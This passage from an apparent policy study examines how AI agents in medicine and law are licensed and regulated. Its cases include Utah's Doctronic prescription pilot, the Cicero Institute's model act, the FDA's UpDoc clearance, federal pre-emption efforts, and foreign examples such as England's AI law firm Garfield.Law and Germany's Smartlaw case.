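Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for an industry's success in weakening the rules that protect the public from it. Stigler's arithmetic also applies to this kind of capture. If a lax rule were worth $100 million a year to three AI companies, each would have over $33 million at stake, far more than any dentist in the earlier example.

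Joe Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute and is a main funder of Certuma, which wants to sell the first independent AI physician, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026). The institute planned to press for its bill in state legislatures later that year. If a state passed it, Certuma could apply for the new licence.

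Lonsdale's venture capital firm, 8VC, has published its own programme, Caliri and Kennedy's *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*. It sorts medical AI into four levels, and the top two have nearly the same names as the top two roles in the Cicero act. Caliri and Kennedy want Congress to stop states from protecting "professional cartels" by banning uses of AI, and they want insurers to pay for AI care. The Cicero Institute is open about the commercial purpose of its act, and its *Unleashing Clinical AI* promises legal certainty for investors and open markets for startups. Other companies are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

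The arguments may still be right. Caliri and Kennedy report that the average wait for a doctor's appointment rose from 21 days to 31 in a decade, which harms patients no matter who points it out. Lobbying is not in itself capture, and the bills failed in Idaho and Iowa. A legislature would come closer to capture if it passed an interested party's text without independent review. The committee that hears the bill should at least know who paid for the drafting.

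### The two-thirds vote

Under the Cicero act, the director of the state's licensing division needs the agreement of two-thirds of an advisory board to adopt a general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI companies may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The director must also publish findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no less restrictive rule would deal with it. ALEC's draft has the same clause. The Cicero Institute says the vote prevents capture by the professions.

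The board in version 2.0 has nine voting members: four licensed clinicians, one member of the public, and four "members-at-large" with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. A general restriction needs votes from two-thirds of all voting members, not just those present, so it takes six votes and an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The clinicians and the public member have only five votes, so the four members-at-large can together block any general restriction. They could also do so in the earlier version, where a restriction needed eight of eleven votes and the other members had seven.

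A governor could fill those four seats with patient-safety experts or with people from AI companies. The membership clause does not exclude people with a financial stake in clinical AI. The governor can also remove any member at any time, without a reason.

The director can loosen a general rule without any vote or findings, but needs six votes to impose a material restriction. If agents from five companies all missed the same drug interaction, the director could discipline each company, but a rule requiring all of them to check for it would need six votes if it counted as a material restriction.

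Supporters can point to the long resistance to nurse practitioners, including the AMA's warning about opioids, which later insurance claims data did not support. Under a simple majority, the four clinicians would need only one more vote to shut out a competitor. But that risk is a reason to keep people with a stake in either medicine or AI off the board. A state could then let a simple majority decide, and require written findings for every major change, whether it loosens or tightens the rules.

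### Four tests, tried on Utah

Because a regulator's motives can't be observed directly, it helps to ask who requested a decision on AI, what evidence there was of harm or benefit, who voted, and whether a narrower rule would have been enough. Utah's dispute over Doctronic's prescription renewals is a useful test of these questions because each side could accuse the other of serving private interests.

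| Question | The board's demand to suspend the pilot | The state's decision to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Clinicians, whose profession does this work | A company that earns money from renewals |
| What evidence? | General risks, no injured patient | Agreement with the company's own physicians, little on benefits |
| Who voted? | At first 11 clinicians by letter, later the board in public | Nobody; officials signed an agreement |
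| Would a narrower rule do? | Yes | Yes |

The case against the board begins with who signed its letter. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), and neither public member did. The signers named no patient whom the system had hurt. They also asked for more than current practice requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that telehealth companies have for years refilled prescriptions for patients whose earlier records their clinicians usually cannot see. A board that applied the letter's standard evenly would have to act against those companies too. The board could also have asked the state to keep requiring a physician's approval for every renewal, or to remove the riskiest drugs, instead of asking it to stop everything.

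Other facts weaken the charge. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May, the board ratified the letter unanimously in an open meeting that both public members attended. The public members explained why they had not signed it, but the minutes do not include their reasons. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no prescribing business to protect, also objected to the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later warned specifically about the blood thinners on the list of drugs, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Physicians also have less money at stake than it might seem, because many already approve refills from a queue between appointments.

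The Utah Division of Professional Licensing denied any financial interest in the outcome, and nothing published contradicts it. But an office can favour a company without earning anything from it. The AI office exists to run pilots, and it worked with Doctronic for months before the board knew of the agreement. The State of Utah's partial list of its healthcare advisers has twelve people, mostly clinicians and researchers, and one is a partner at a venture capital firm. One investor among twelve is a minor concern, but the state should say whether he has a stake in any company that applies.

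The state also waived more rules than it needed to for the test. Doctronic's AI could have renewed prescriptions while the company still had to keep medical records and physicians could still be disciplined for poor supervision. A public vote before the launch might have exposed both problems, along with the terms of service that disclaimed malpractice.

The board asked for too much and the state consulted too little, but neither looks captured on this evidence. Both have since softened their positions. The state shortened the drug list and had the liability terms clarified. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June show the board discussing a joint working group instead of suspension, after hearing from the FSMB, the state medical association and outside researchers.

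The independent evaluation of the pilot will be a harder test for both. If it finds the renewals safe and the board still wants to stop them, there will be much stronger reason to suspect that physicians are protecting their work. If it finds serious errors and the state extends the agreement anyway, the state's relationship with the company will come under suspicion.

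## State borders and federal law

Utah's decisions about Doctronic apply only in Utah. The company connects customers to licensed physicians in all fifty states, according to Open Minds' *Doctronic AI Begins Renewing Prescriptions For Those With Chronic Disease In Utah*, but its AI may renew prescriptions only under an agreement with Utah.

A professional licence applies only in the state that issues it, because a state statute creates it and no legislature can authorize work in another state. In medicine, the law normally treats care as happening where the patient is. A physician in Denver who treats someone in Boise by video is practising in Idaho and needs Idaho's permission. An AI agent can talk to patients in every state at once, and each conversation falls under the practice act of the patient's state.

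### A traveller runs out of pills

Suppose a woman from Reno, Nevada, runs out of lisinopril on a ski trip to Utah. An AI agent that may lawfully renew prescriptions for anyone in Utah renews hers for 90 days, and a local pharmacy fills it. The operator needed no authorization from Nevada because the patient was in Utah at the time.

Two weeks later, at home, she develops a dry cough, a common side effect of lisinopril, and asks the agent about it. If the agent advises her to stop the drug, the operator may be practising medicine in Nevada without a licence, and Utah's waiver does not protect it there. If the agent refuses to answer, she loses contact with the provider that renewed the drug. A Utah physician could face the same problem, although some states let out-of-state clinicians follow up with patients they have already treated.

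The operator of a medical agent can partly solve the problem of differing state rules by checking the user's location. Software can switch to another state's rules as soon as a phone crosses the border, whereas a physician may not know where a patient is calling from. But an insulin agent that switched itself off when its user flew to Chicago could do more harm than one that kept running in violation of Illinois law. States could let an agent continue a visitor's existing treatment for, say, 30 days without starting anything new, and require it to arrange a handover to a local clinician.

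In law, the client's location is less decisive in determining which state regulates the advice. If the same woman, while in Utah, asks a legal agent about her lease in Reno, the answer depends on Nevada law and any lawsuit would take place in Nevada. Both states have a reasonable claim to regulate the advice.

### Whether a compact could carry an AI authorization

Physicians who want to work in several states can use the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which about 40 states have enacted with identical wording. A physician's home state checks her record once, and each other state she chooses then issues its own licence. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse needs only one licence, which the other member states recognise, but must follow the practice act of whichever state the patient is in. Some states also have telehealth rules. Florida, for example, lets clinicians licensed elsewhere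 register to treat patients there remotely.

The medical compact covers only people who have graduated from medical school, so no AI agent could use it as it stands. An amendment takes effect only when every member state has enacted it. States could write a new compact for AI, so that an operator would not have to prove the same thing separately to each of the fifty states.

The physicians' compact would be a poor template, though. A physician's home state depends on where she lives or works, so she cannot easily pick a lenient board, but an AI operator could open an office wherever the test was easiest. The member states would therefore need a common test. If one state suspends or revokes a physician's licence, the medical compact also automatically suspends her other compact licences for 90 days. Applied to an agent with millions of patients, that rule would let one board cut off all of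 them. A compact for AI could instead stop the agent from taking new patients until the other states had reviewed the evidence.

### What the states have chosen

By June 2026 four states (Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah) had enacted sandboxes for AI in healthcare and seven more had bills pending, according to the FSMB count that Sherman reports. The count depends on how a sandbox is defined. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* describes Delaware's measure as an instruction to draft legislation for an agentic AI sandbox, while Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as having active programmes. The number may rise soon, because a national coalition is preparing sandbox bills for the 2027 legislative sessions.

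In Texas, a company needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any other relevant agency. For a medical agent, that would presumably include the Texas Medical Board, giving it a veto that Utah's board lacks.

Other states have restricted what AI may do without a clinician, mostly in mental health. Tennessee and Vermont have such laws (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026), as does Nebraska (Hooper Lundy, 2026).

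| State | What it decided | Effect on an autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Waives named rules for one company at a time | May renew listed drugs or treat acne |
| Texas | Lets approved companies test AI without the usual licences | May do what the approval covers |
| Vermont | Bars AI from delivering mental health services independently | May not provide therapy |
| Tennessee | Bars AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | May not claim the title |
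| Nebraska | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bars them from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care | May not claim the purpose |

A state can be permissive about one kind of AI work and strict about another. Utah has gone furthest with AI prescribing, but MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* also includes it on a map of states with laws on therapy chatbots. The distinction is reasonable because a prescription renewal follows a checklist and passes through a pharmacist, while nobody checks a therapy chatbot's replies before they reach the patient.

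### A product that practises

Traditionally, the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate the people who use them. For example, the FDA deals with the maker of a defective surgical stapler, while a state board deals with a surgeon who uses a good stapler badly. Federal law also forbids the FDA to interfere with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient.

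An AI agent is a product that also decides what a particular patient should do. UpDoc, the insulin system, strains the traditional division between regulating products and regulating medical practice. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced the clearance six months later and described UpDoc as the first software cleared as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models.

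The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older one called d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the system safely. An earlier randomized trial tested the technology, but the company was founded only after the trial ended, according to Digital Health Insights.

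The language model does less than the word "agent" suggests. It talks with the patient and records blood sugar readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms. Fixed rules determine the dose by applying the clinician's plan, which includes the starting and maximum doses. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention. This would protect the diabetic patient with a stomach bug if she mentioned it.

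UpDoc therefore fits the old division fairly well. The FDA can judge the calculator, and a state board can judge the clinician's plan.

The clearance also partly addresses the problem of changing software. The FDA approved a plan listing six categories of change that the company may make without a new application, such as adding languages or raising the maximum dose that a clinician can set. Every change must pass all the company's automated tests and keep the fixed dosing rules. None of the six categories covers replacing the language model, so the company would need a new FDA review if a replacement could significantly affect safety. State boards could attach a similar plan to an agent's licence.

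### Whether AI prescribing needs FDA clearance

Doctronic's AI is harder to divide between state and federal authority because it decides whether to renew a prescription. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that such software is a medical device under FDA guidance. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but an agent that acts without a clinician fits that exemption poorly. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which is for the states to regulate.

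Both descriptions are accurate, so neither settles who has authority. If prescribing removed software from the FDA's control, as Utah argues, a company could escape device review by giving its product more independence. That is a strong reason to doubt Utah's argument. Law360 reports that Chris Robertson, a Boston University law professor, has criticised the FDA for not stepping in.

Federal law also allows pharmacists to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and a drug dispensed any other way counts as misbranded. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that Gerke, Cohen and Parikh raised this rule as a concern in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctronic's renewals go out under a physician's name, which may satisfy the wording of the rule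 even when no physician has reviewed them.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would change the rule. According to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an AI system would count as a practitioner if a state had authorized it under a statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the system. Doctronic launched with the state's permission but no FDA clearance, and UpDoc has clearance but relies on a clinician's prescription, so neither would currently qualify. The bill had not left committee by April 2026.

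Requiring both approvals would let a cautious state refuse and stop a permissive one from acting alone. But the bill would allow clearance by the same route UpDoc used, which can be completed without a clinical study. That may be enough for a calculator that follows a physician's plan, but it would be far too little for software that takes the physician's place.

The FDA is reconsidering its approach to devices that use generative AI and published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency might evaluate these devices somewhat as regulators evaluate physicians. If the FDA tests competence, it will take on part of the work of licensing boards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) explains that the discussion paper would sort devices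 by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A device that renews blood thinner prescriptions would score the same for independence as one that renews allergy sprays, but much higher for harm. Some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* (Law360).

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

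Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It matters to licensing boards because their powers come from state statutes, but so far Congress has not passed a general law pre-empting state AI rules.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the order does not repeal the states' authority over medical practice or prescribing. The order could not do so alone, because the power to pre-empt state law belongs to Congress, as Alon Bergman told Penn LDI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides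 some conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. An earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The July version would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules for companies and people who use AI. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so her version has a better chance than it would have had in July.

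The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect ordinary licensing, because a practice act applies to everyone and a physician who relies on an agent is a user. The Act would be more likely to override a state licence for AI systems, which would apply only to AI and would probably require testing and incident reports. The risk would be greatest for a company that built a frontier model and also used it to offer medical care, since a court might treat the company as a developer. Trahan's version would protect stricter state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws were stricter. The Cicero Institute's act, for example, requires insurance and annual reports but also caps damages.

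Older law on medical devices could matter sooner. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from adding their own safety requirements to those the FDA sets for a particular device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let an injured patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared by comparison with an older one. The FDA cleared UpDoc the same way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a similar suit because the device had passed the FDA's full approval process. If the FDA fully approved an AI agent, states might be unable to require their own exams, and injured patients might lose their best claim against the maker.

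### One standard or fifty experiments

Bressman wants national standards, citing the history of medicine. In the nineteenth century, American medical schools varied enormously. The Flexner Report of 1910 exposed the worst of them, and every state now relies on much the same training and examinations, although each still grants its own licences. Bergman's proposed federal office would similarly certify competence and leave scope of practice and supervision to the states.

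This division makes sense because an agent is equally competent in every state, though its surroundings vary. A high potassium level is as dangerous in Reno as in Salt Lake City. But whether an agent may treat someone alone should depend partly on how quickly a clinician can take over, which differs between a city and a remote county.

The case for state experiments is that federal regulators have been slow and their mistakes can affect the whole country at once. Utah tested AI prescribing while the FDA was still working out its questions, and the state could drop flecainide from the list without an act of Congress. A single national regulator would also give AI companies only one agency to lobby.

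States that test AI agents separately will learn little unless they combine their results. It takes about 3,000 supervised patients to be reasonably sure of seeing a mistake that an agent makes once in 1,000 patients. A state that supervises 300 has only about a 26 percent chance of seeing it, but ten such states could together reach 3,000 if they used the same version of the agent and counted mistakes in the same way. The states could start now without Congress by agreeing on what counts as a serious error and publishing their results for each version.

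## What regulators in other countries have done

Most American states license lawyers but not law firms. England and Wales license both, which allowed an AI company to become a law firm there. Elsewhere, courts and ministries have decided that some legal software does no work reserved for lawyers, a bar association has taken action against a law firm over its chatbot, and China has banned AI from writing prescriptions.

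### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the main regulator of English solicitors and their firms, authorised Garfield.Law. The company helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A customer uploads invoices and contracts, and its system writes the letters and court papers and guides the customer up to trial. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action and £50 for the claim itself, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*.

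Before authorising the firm, the SRA asked how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, the area where language models are most likely to invent things, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must carry insurance, and the SRA planned to monitor claims more closely during the launch. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

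Garfield is not an AI agent in the full sense. A builder who approves a claim form consents to it but can't judge whether it is legally sound, so a solicitor checks that. The founder, Philip Young, said in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that he checked each document himself and would hire more solicitors if there were too many for him to check.

Clients of one AI-powered law firm have started more than 600 claims in just over a year and recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to the firm's own figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. That is two or three new claims each working day, which so far seems few enough for one person to review. At a hundred times the volume, the reviewer would face about 240 a day and have the same difficulty reviewing every decision as a clinic does.

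Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that lawyers rarely change Garfield's drafts and that the human reviewer may soon be more of a risk than a benefit. The lawyers may make few changes because the drafts are good or because they have stopped checking them carefully. The SRA could test this by planting errors in a sample of drafts and seeing whether the lawyers catch them.

In June 2026 Garfield won its first reported trial, for a freelance consultant owed £7,000. It prepared the claim, the reply to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case. In a Channel 4 television test, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's because it contained more information. The trainee's claim cost £1,080 including tax, and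 Garfield's cost £120. The winner of a small claim normally cannot recover a solicitor's fees, so the trainee's fee would have used up almost a quarter of the debt.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised another technology-only firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration. Its system follows fixed rules and does not use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. Thomas found in April that no other country had followed the SRA's approach. Australia still had no equivalent firm in June, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026).

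### What a firm's licence adds

English solicitors and their firms have separate codes of conduct. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published in August, explains how both apply to the use of AI. AI is not a legal person, so solicitors are accountable for their work however they prepare it, and for the work of anyone they supervise. Firms must have effective systems for managing the risks of AI. They are also accountable for work they carry out through contractors, and their managers share responsibility for compliance.

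Suppose a software update makes a debt-collection system claim interest at the wrong rate, and 300 letters go out before anyone notices.

| | Only the lawyer has a licence | The firm has one too |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Nobody has to approve the system | The regulator can question the firm and set conditions |
| After the error | The regulator can discipline the lawyer who approved the letters | It can act against the lawyer, the firm or both |
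| The other 299 letters | The lawyer must correct those she knows of | The firm must find and correct them all |
| If the lawyer leaves | Her responsibility for the system goes with her | The firm's duties continue |
| Insurance | Optional for lawyers in most US states | Compulsory |

Licensing firms suits software better than licensing individuals because the firm controls the system. English regulation also licenses individual lawyers. Similarly, a state could license a clinical AI company and still hold its medical director responsible.

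Garfield's licence does not cover the company that trained the underlying model. The SRA can hold Garfield responsible for a supplier's mistake but cannot question the supplier's engineers. English regulation also leaves out most legal advice. Parliament reserved only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and anyone may give legal advice for money. A company whose chatbot explains a lease to a tenant needs no licence, and a company that wants to avoid the SRA can offer only services of this kind.

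### Mazur and delegated litigation

How much of a solicitor's litigation work a human assistant may do was long disputed. In September 2025, in a case about who had run a claim for unpaid legal fees, the High Court held that an unauthorised person may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. Many firms had relied for decades on experienced staff who were not solicitors, and conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime.

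The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members include many of those staff, appealed. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on March 31, 2026, in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026), written by the institute's solicitors, quotes the main passages. The court separated the tasks of litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing the tasks and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do any of the tasks for a solicitor who keeps responsibility and arranges proper supervision. The solicitor will need to approve some work in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough.

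Like the engineers' rule of responsible charge, the ruling depends on who controls the work, but it differs in accepting that a solicitor may control documents she has never read. An AI system that issues routine debt claims, with a solicitor who designed its limits and reads one claim in ten, looks a lot like the supervised clerk the judges had in mind.

The ruling, however, concerned work done by people. After the High Court's decision, Young argued that Garfield was unaffected because software is not a "person" and so cannot conduct litigation in the statutory sense. If the High Court had been right, his argument would have had the strange result that software could issue a claim that an experienced clerk could not. The Court of Appeal's reasoning avoids this because it depends on an authorised person being responsible for the work, whether a clerk or a program does it. According to CMS,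 the Law Society, the solicitors' professional association, pressed the SRA to say how the ruling applies to AI.

Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority expanded its guidance from nine pages to 24 in June. Solicitors may now delegate through defined work processes and case management systems, as long as unusual problems are referred to a supervisor and the solicitor can show that she directed the case. They should also record the reasons for the system's design. A solicitor with her own caseload who reviewed the work of ten paralegals every few months would not meet the standard. AI tools may support supervision, but an authorised individual must be accountable for the process and the result.

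Firms can apply most of this to agents with little change. The SRA also warned that it may act where an unauthorised individual decides strategy, or deals with courts and opponents as though responsible for the case. An agent that chose which defence to plead and then accepted a settlement offer would be doing both.

In England, an operator could offer a tenant fighting her eviction an agent that gives legal advice, handles correspondence and gathers evidence, all without a licence. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal thought these kinds of work were unlikely to count as conducting litigation. If the agent also filed her defence and ran the case with no solicitor involved, the operator might be committing a crime, depending on whether it had taken responsibility for the case or had only done something mechanical. The same service could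 be lawful if a solicitor took responsibility for the case and supervised the agent properly.

After the ruling, the Law Society revised its advice, as Legal Futures reported in May. If a firm has a system of supervision, the regulator, not the criminal courts, now decides whether it is good enough. This change is sensible for AI because few solicitors would try a new system if a badly chosen sample could make them criminally liable. It also gives regulators more to decide, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees them, found their approaches to Mazur inconsistent, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026).

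### Software that does no reserved work

German law reserves much more legal work than English law does. Germany's Legal Services Act covers any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* (Meyer and Luz Barreiros, 2025) explains that a contract for an unauthorised service is void and that the provider must compensate a client who loses money through bad advice. Competitors can also go to court to stop the service.

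The publisher Wolters Kluwer sold a contract generator called Smartlaw. Users answered multiple-choice and open questions, and the program added or removed blocks of text to produce an individual draft. The publisher advertised documents "in lawyer quality" that were cheaper and faster than a lawyer's. The Hamburg bar sued, and the three courts that heard the case differed in their answers or their reasons. The appeal court in Cologne reasoned that only humans can perform a legal service.

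Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided for the publisher of the Smartlaw contract generator in September 2021. The court's official summary, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2021), limits the ruling to generators that call up standard clauses based on the answers a user chooses to a set of questions. According to RAK Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), the court found that the publisher was not acting in anyone's specific affairs because it had written the program for typical situations before any customer arrived. The American judge in *Janson v. LegalZoom* had been less lenient toward a similar product.

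According to Koster (2021), the Hamburg bar worried that the Act would protect nobody if anyone could sell complex contracts as long as a machine wrote them. That worry is overstated for Smartlaw, whose lawyers could read every clause before the program used it, but it is serious for a chatbot. A language model writes a new answer to each user's story, so the argument that the work was finished in advance no longer holds. If a court instead adopted the Cologne judges' view that only humans perform legal services, the Act would exempt the least predictable software.

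German law also allows some legal services under a registration narrower than a lawyer's licence. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a registered debt-collection company to run an online rent calculator and then reclaim excess rent from landlords for a fee. The company acts for one tenant against one landlord, which is much closer to an AI agent's work than drafting a contract is. The German consumer federation, vzbv, wants to extend the idea. In its *Evaluierung Legal Tech Gesetz* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register that was still current in June 2026, it asks for a separate category of permission for legal technology, with professional duties attached. Such a rule would answer the Hamburg bar's complaint better than a ban, because it would apply to the software the court left unregulated.

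Japan's Ministry of Justice issued guidance in August 2023 that reached a result similar to the German court's. Article 72 of the Attorney Act forbids people who are not lawyers to handle legal matters for pay, and companies selling AI contract review did not know whether it applied to them. The ministry explained that a service breaks the rule only if the provider is paid, the matter is a legal case, and the service amounts to legal work such as giving an expert opinion. An ordinary contract between companies that have no dispute is usually not a legal case, but a settlement agreement over unpaid goods usually is. The ministry also accepted tools when a lawyer uses them and checks and corrects the results.

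The Japanese test is easy for a business to apply, because a company normally knows whether it is in a dispute. It also draws a sensible line for agents. An agent that marks unusual clauses in a supply contract would be permitted, while one that negotiated over a broken contract for a fee would need a lawyer. But the test is only the ministry's interpretation of the statute, and a court could read the statute differently. Ordinary contracts can also cause large losses, so the absence of a dispute is at best a rough guide to risk.

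### A bar association against a chatbot

In South Korea the profession acted first. In March 2024 the law firm Daeryuk Aju opened a free chatbot, built with a technology company, that answered the public's legal questions at any hour. The Korean Bar Association, which is run by lawyers and can discipline them, objected that a machine was giving legal advice and that a company without a lawyer's licence was involved. The association began disciplinary proceedings, and in October the firm closed the chatbot.

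The Korean bar association had a fair point about quality, since nobody read the chatbot's answers before they went out. But it had power only over the law firm. The case removed a chatbot backed by accountable lawyers, while Koreans could still put the same questions to ChatGPT, whose maker has no Korean lawyers to discipline. The association would have done more for the public by asking the firm to test the answers, publish the error rate and have a lawyer follow up on urgent cases.

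Korean lawyers had a financial interest in the outcome, and their association's record gives some reason for suspicion. The association had earlier disciplined 123 lawyers for joining LawTalk, a website for finding lawyers. The Ministry of Justice's disciplinary committee cancelled all the penalties in September 2023. That appeal route gives Korean lawyers the kind of supervision by disinterested officials that the US Supreme Court asked for in the North Carolina dentists' case. But it helps only those who pursue an appeal, and Daeryuk Aju shut its service before anyone outside the profession had ruled on it. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, does not settle who may give legal advice.

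### China's ban on AI prescriptions

China's National Health Commission issued rules for online care in 2022 that bar AI software from standing in for a doctor in diagnosis and treatment. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and the rules prohibit using AI to generate one automatically. In February 2025, health insurance officials in Hunan province repeated the ban for online hospitals.

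The same 2022 rules forbid supplying a drug before the prescription exists. Some online pharmacies had let customers choose a medicine first and obtained the prescription afterwards. Software that writes prescriptions in seconds makes that practice easier, so the ban is partly aimed at sellers who want a prescription for every order. Doctronic's fee for each renewal in Utah creates a similar incentive to approve renewals, though a clinician has already prescribed the drugs.

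In November 2025 China's health commission and other agencies published a plan to bring AI aids for diagnosis and treatment to nearly all primary care clinics by 2030. A doctor in a village clinic may therefore soon have an AI suggestion for most patients and a legal duty to write every prescription personally. A rule on who signs is easy to enforce, but it does not ensure that the doctor thinks about each prescription. Mississippi's bill on electronic sign-off has the same defect.

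### Guidance for doctors and lawyers

Other regulators have mostly applied their existing standards to AI. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, has relied on its general standards, *Good Medical Practice*, revised in 2024. Doctors who use AI are responsible for the decisions they make with it and should work within their competence. In September 2025 Britain's regulator of medicines and devices set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, and any larger change will probably come from that commission.

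Ahpra, the Australian agency that works with the national boards for medicine, nursing and other health professions, published advice on AI in August 2024. Practitioners must apply human judgement to any AI output. The FSMB uses the same phrase, and it is just as hard to apply to an agent. Ahpra added that approval of a tool by the country's medicines regulator does not reduce the practitioner's responsibility. In 2025 the medicines regulator made clear that note-taking software counts as a medical device if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments. A physician cannot always tell when an update has turned a product into a medical device.

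In Canada, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta advised doctors in 2023 who use AI to write patient records to check the notes and get the patient's consent. The Law Society of Ontario's April 2024 white paper on generative AI applies lawyers' ordinary duties to the technology, much as the ABA's opinion does. Ontario has also run a sandbox for legal technology since 2021.

This guidance applies only to licence holders, so its value depends on how much work the law reserves for them. In Britain a company may offer a diagnosis without a doctor, as long as it doesn't claim to be a doctor, but only certain professionals may prescribe. Australian law also protects professional titles more than tasks. Ontario restricts a list of controlled acts, including prescribing and telling a person what disease is causing their symptoms when they are likely to rely on the answer.

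Emilie, the chatbot that claimed to be a Pennsylvania psychiatrist, would raise a problem of false titles in Ontario, Britain and Australia. A chatbot that made no such claim but told a user he probably had depression would raise a licensing problem only in Ontario. In Britain and Australia, regulators would have to rely on medical device or consumer protection law, so medical regulators there have a smaller role in overseeing software that patients use by themselves.

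### What can be inferred from the differences

The legal systems differ in who may own a law firm, how much work they reserve, and who disciplines lawyers.

| | May outside investors own a law firm? | Work reserved for lawyers | Who disciplines lawyers | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Yes | A short list, without general advice | The SRA, separate from the Law Society, and a tribunal | AI firm authorised, with solicitors responsible |
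| Germany | No | Legal assessment of an individual case | Regional bars and lawyers' courts | Contract generator needs no licence |
| Japan | No | Paid work on legal cases | Bar associations | Contract review is lawful outside disputes |
| South Korea | No | Most paid legal work | The bar, with an appeal to the ministry | Law firm withdrew its chatbot |

England is the most open in every column, so its example cannot show which of the three differences mattered. Outside ownership probably helped. Garfield has private investors and a team of about 15, only five of them lawyers, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A German law firm could not raise money that way. In December 2024 the European Court of Justice held that EU law lets Germany keep purely financial investors out of law firms, and RAK Köln's *Kammerforum digital* (2026), the Cologne bar's magazine,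 still described outside ownership as a big issue in June. Investors can still fund legal software in Germany, but the software company cannot also be the law firm, as in most American states.

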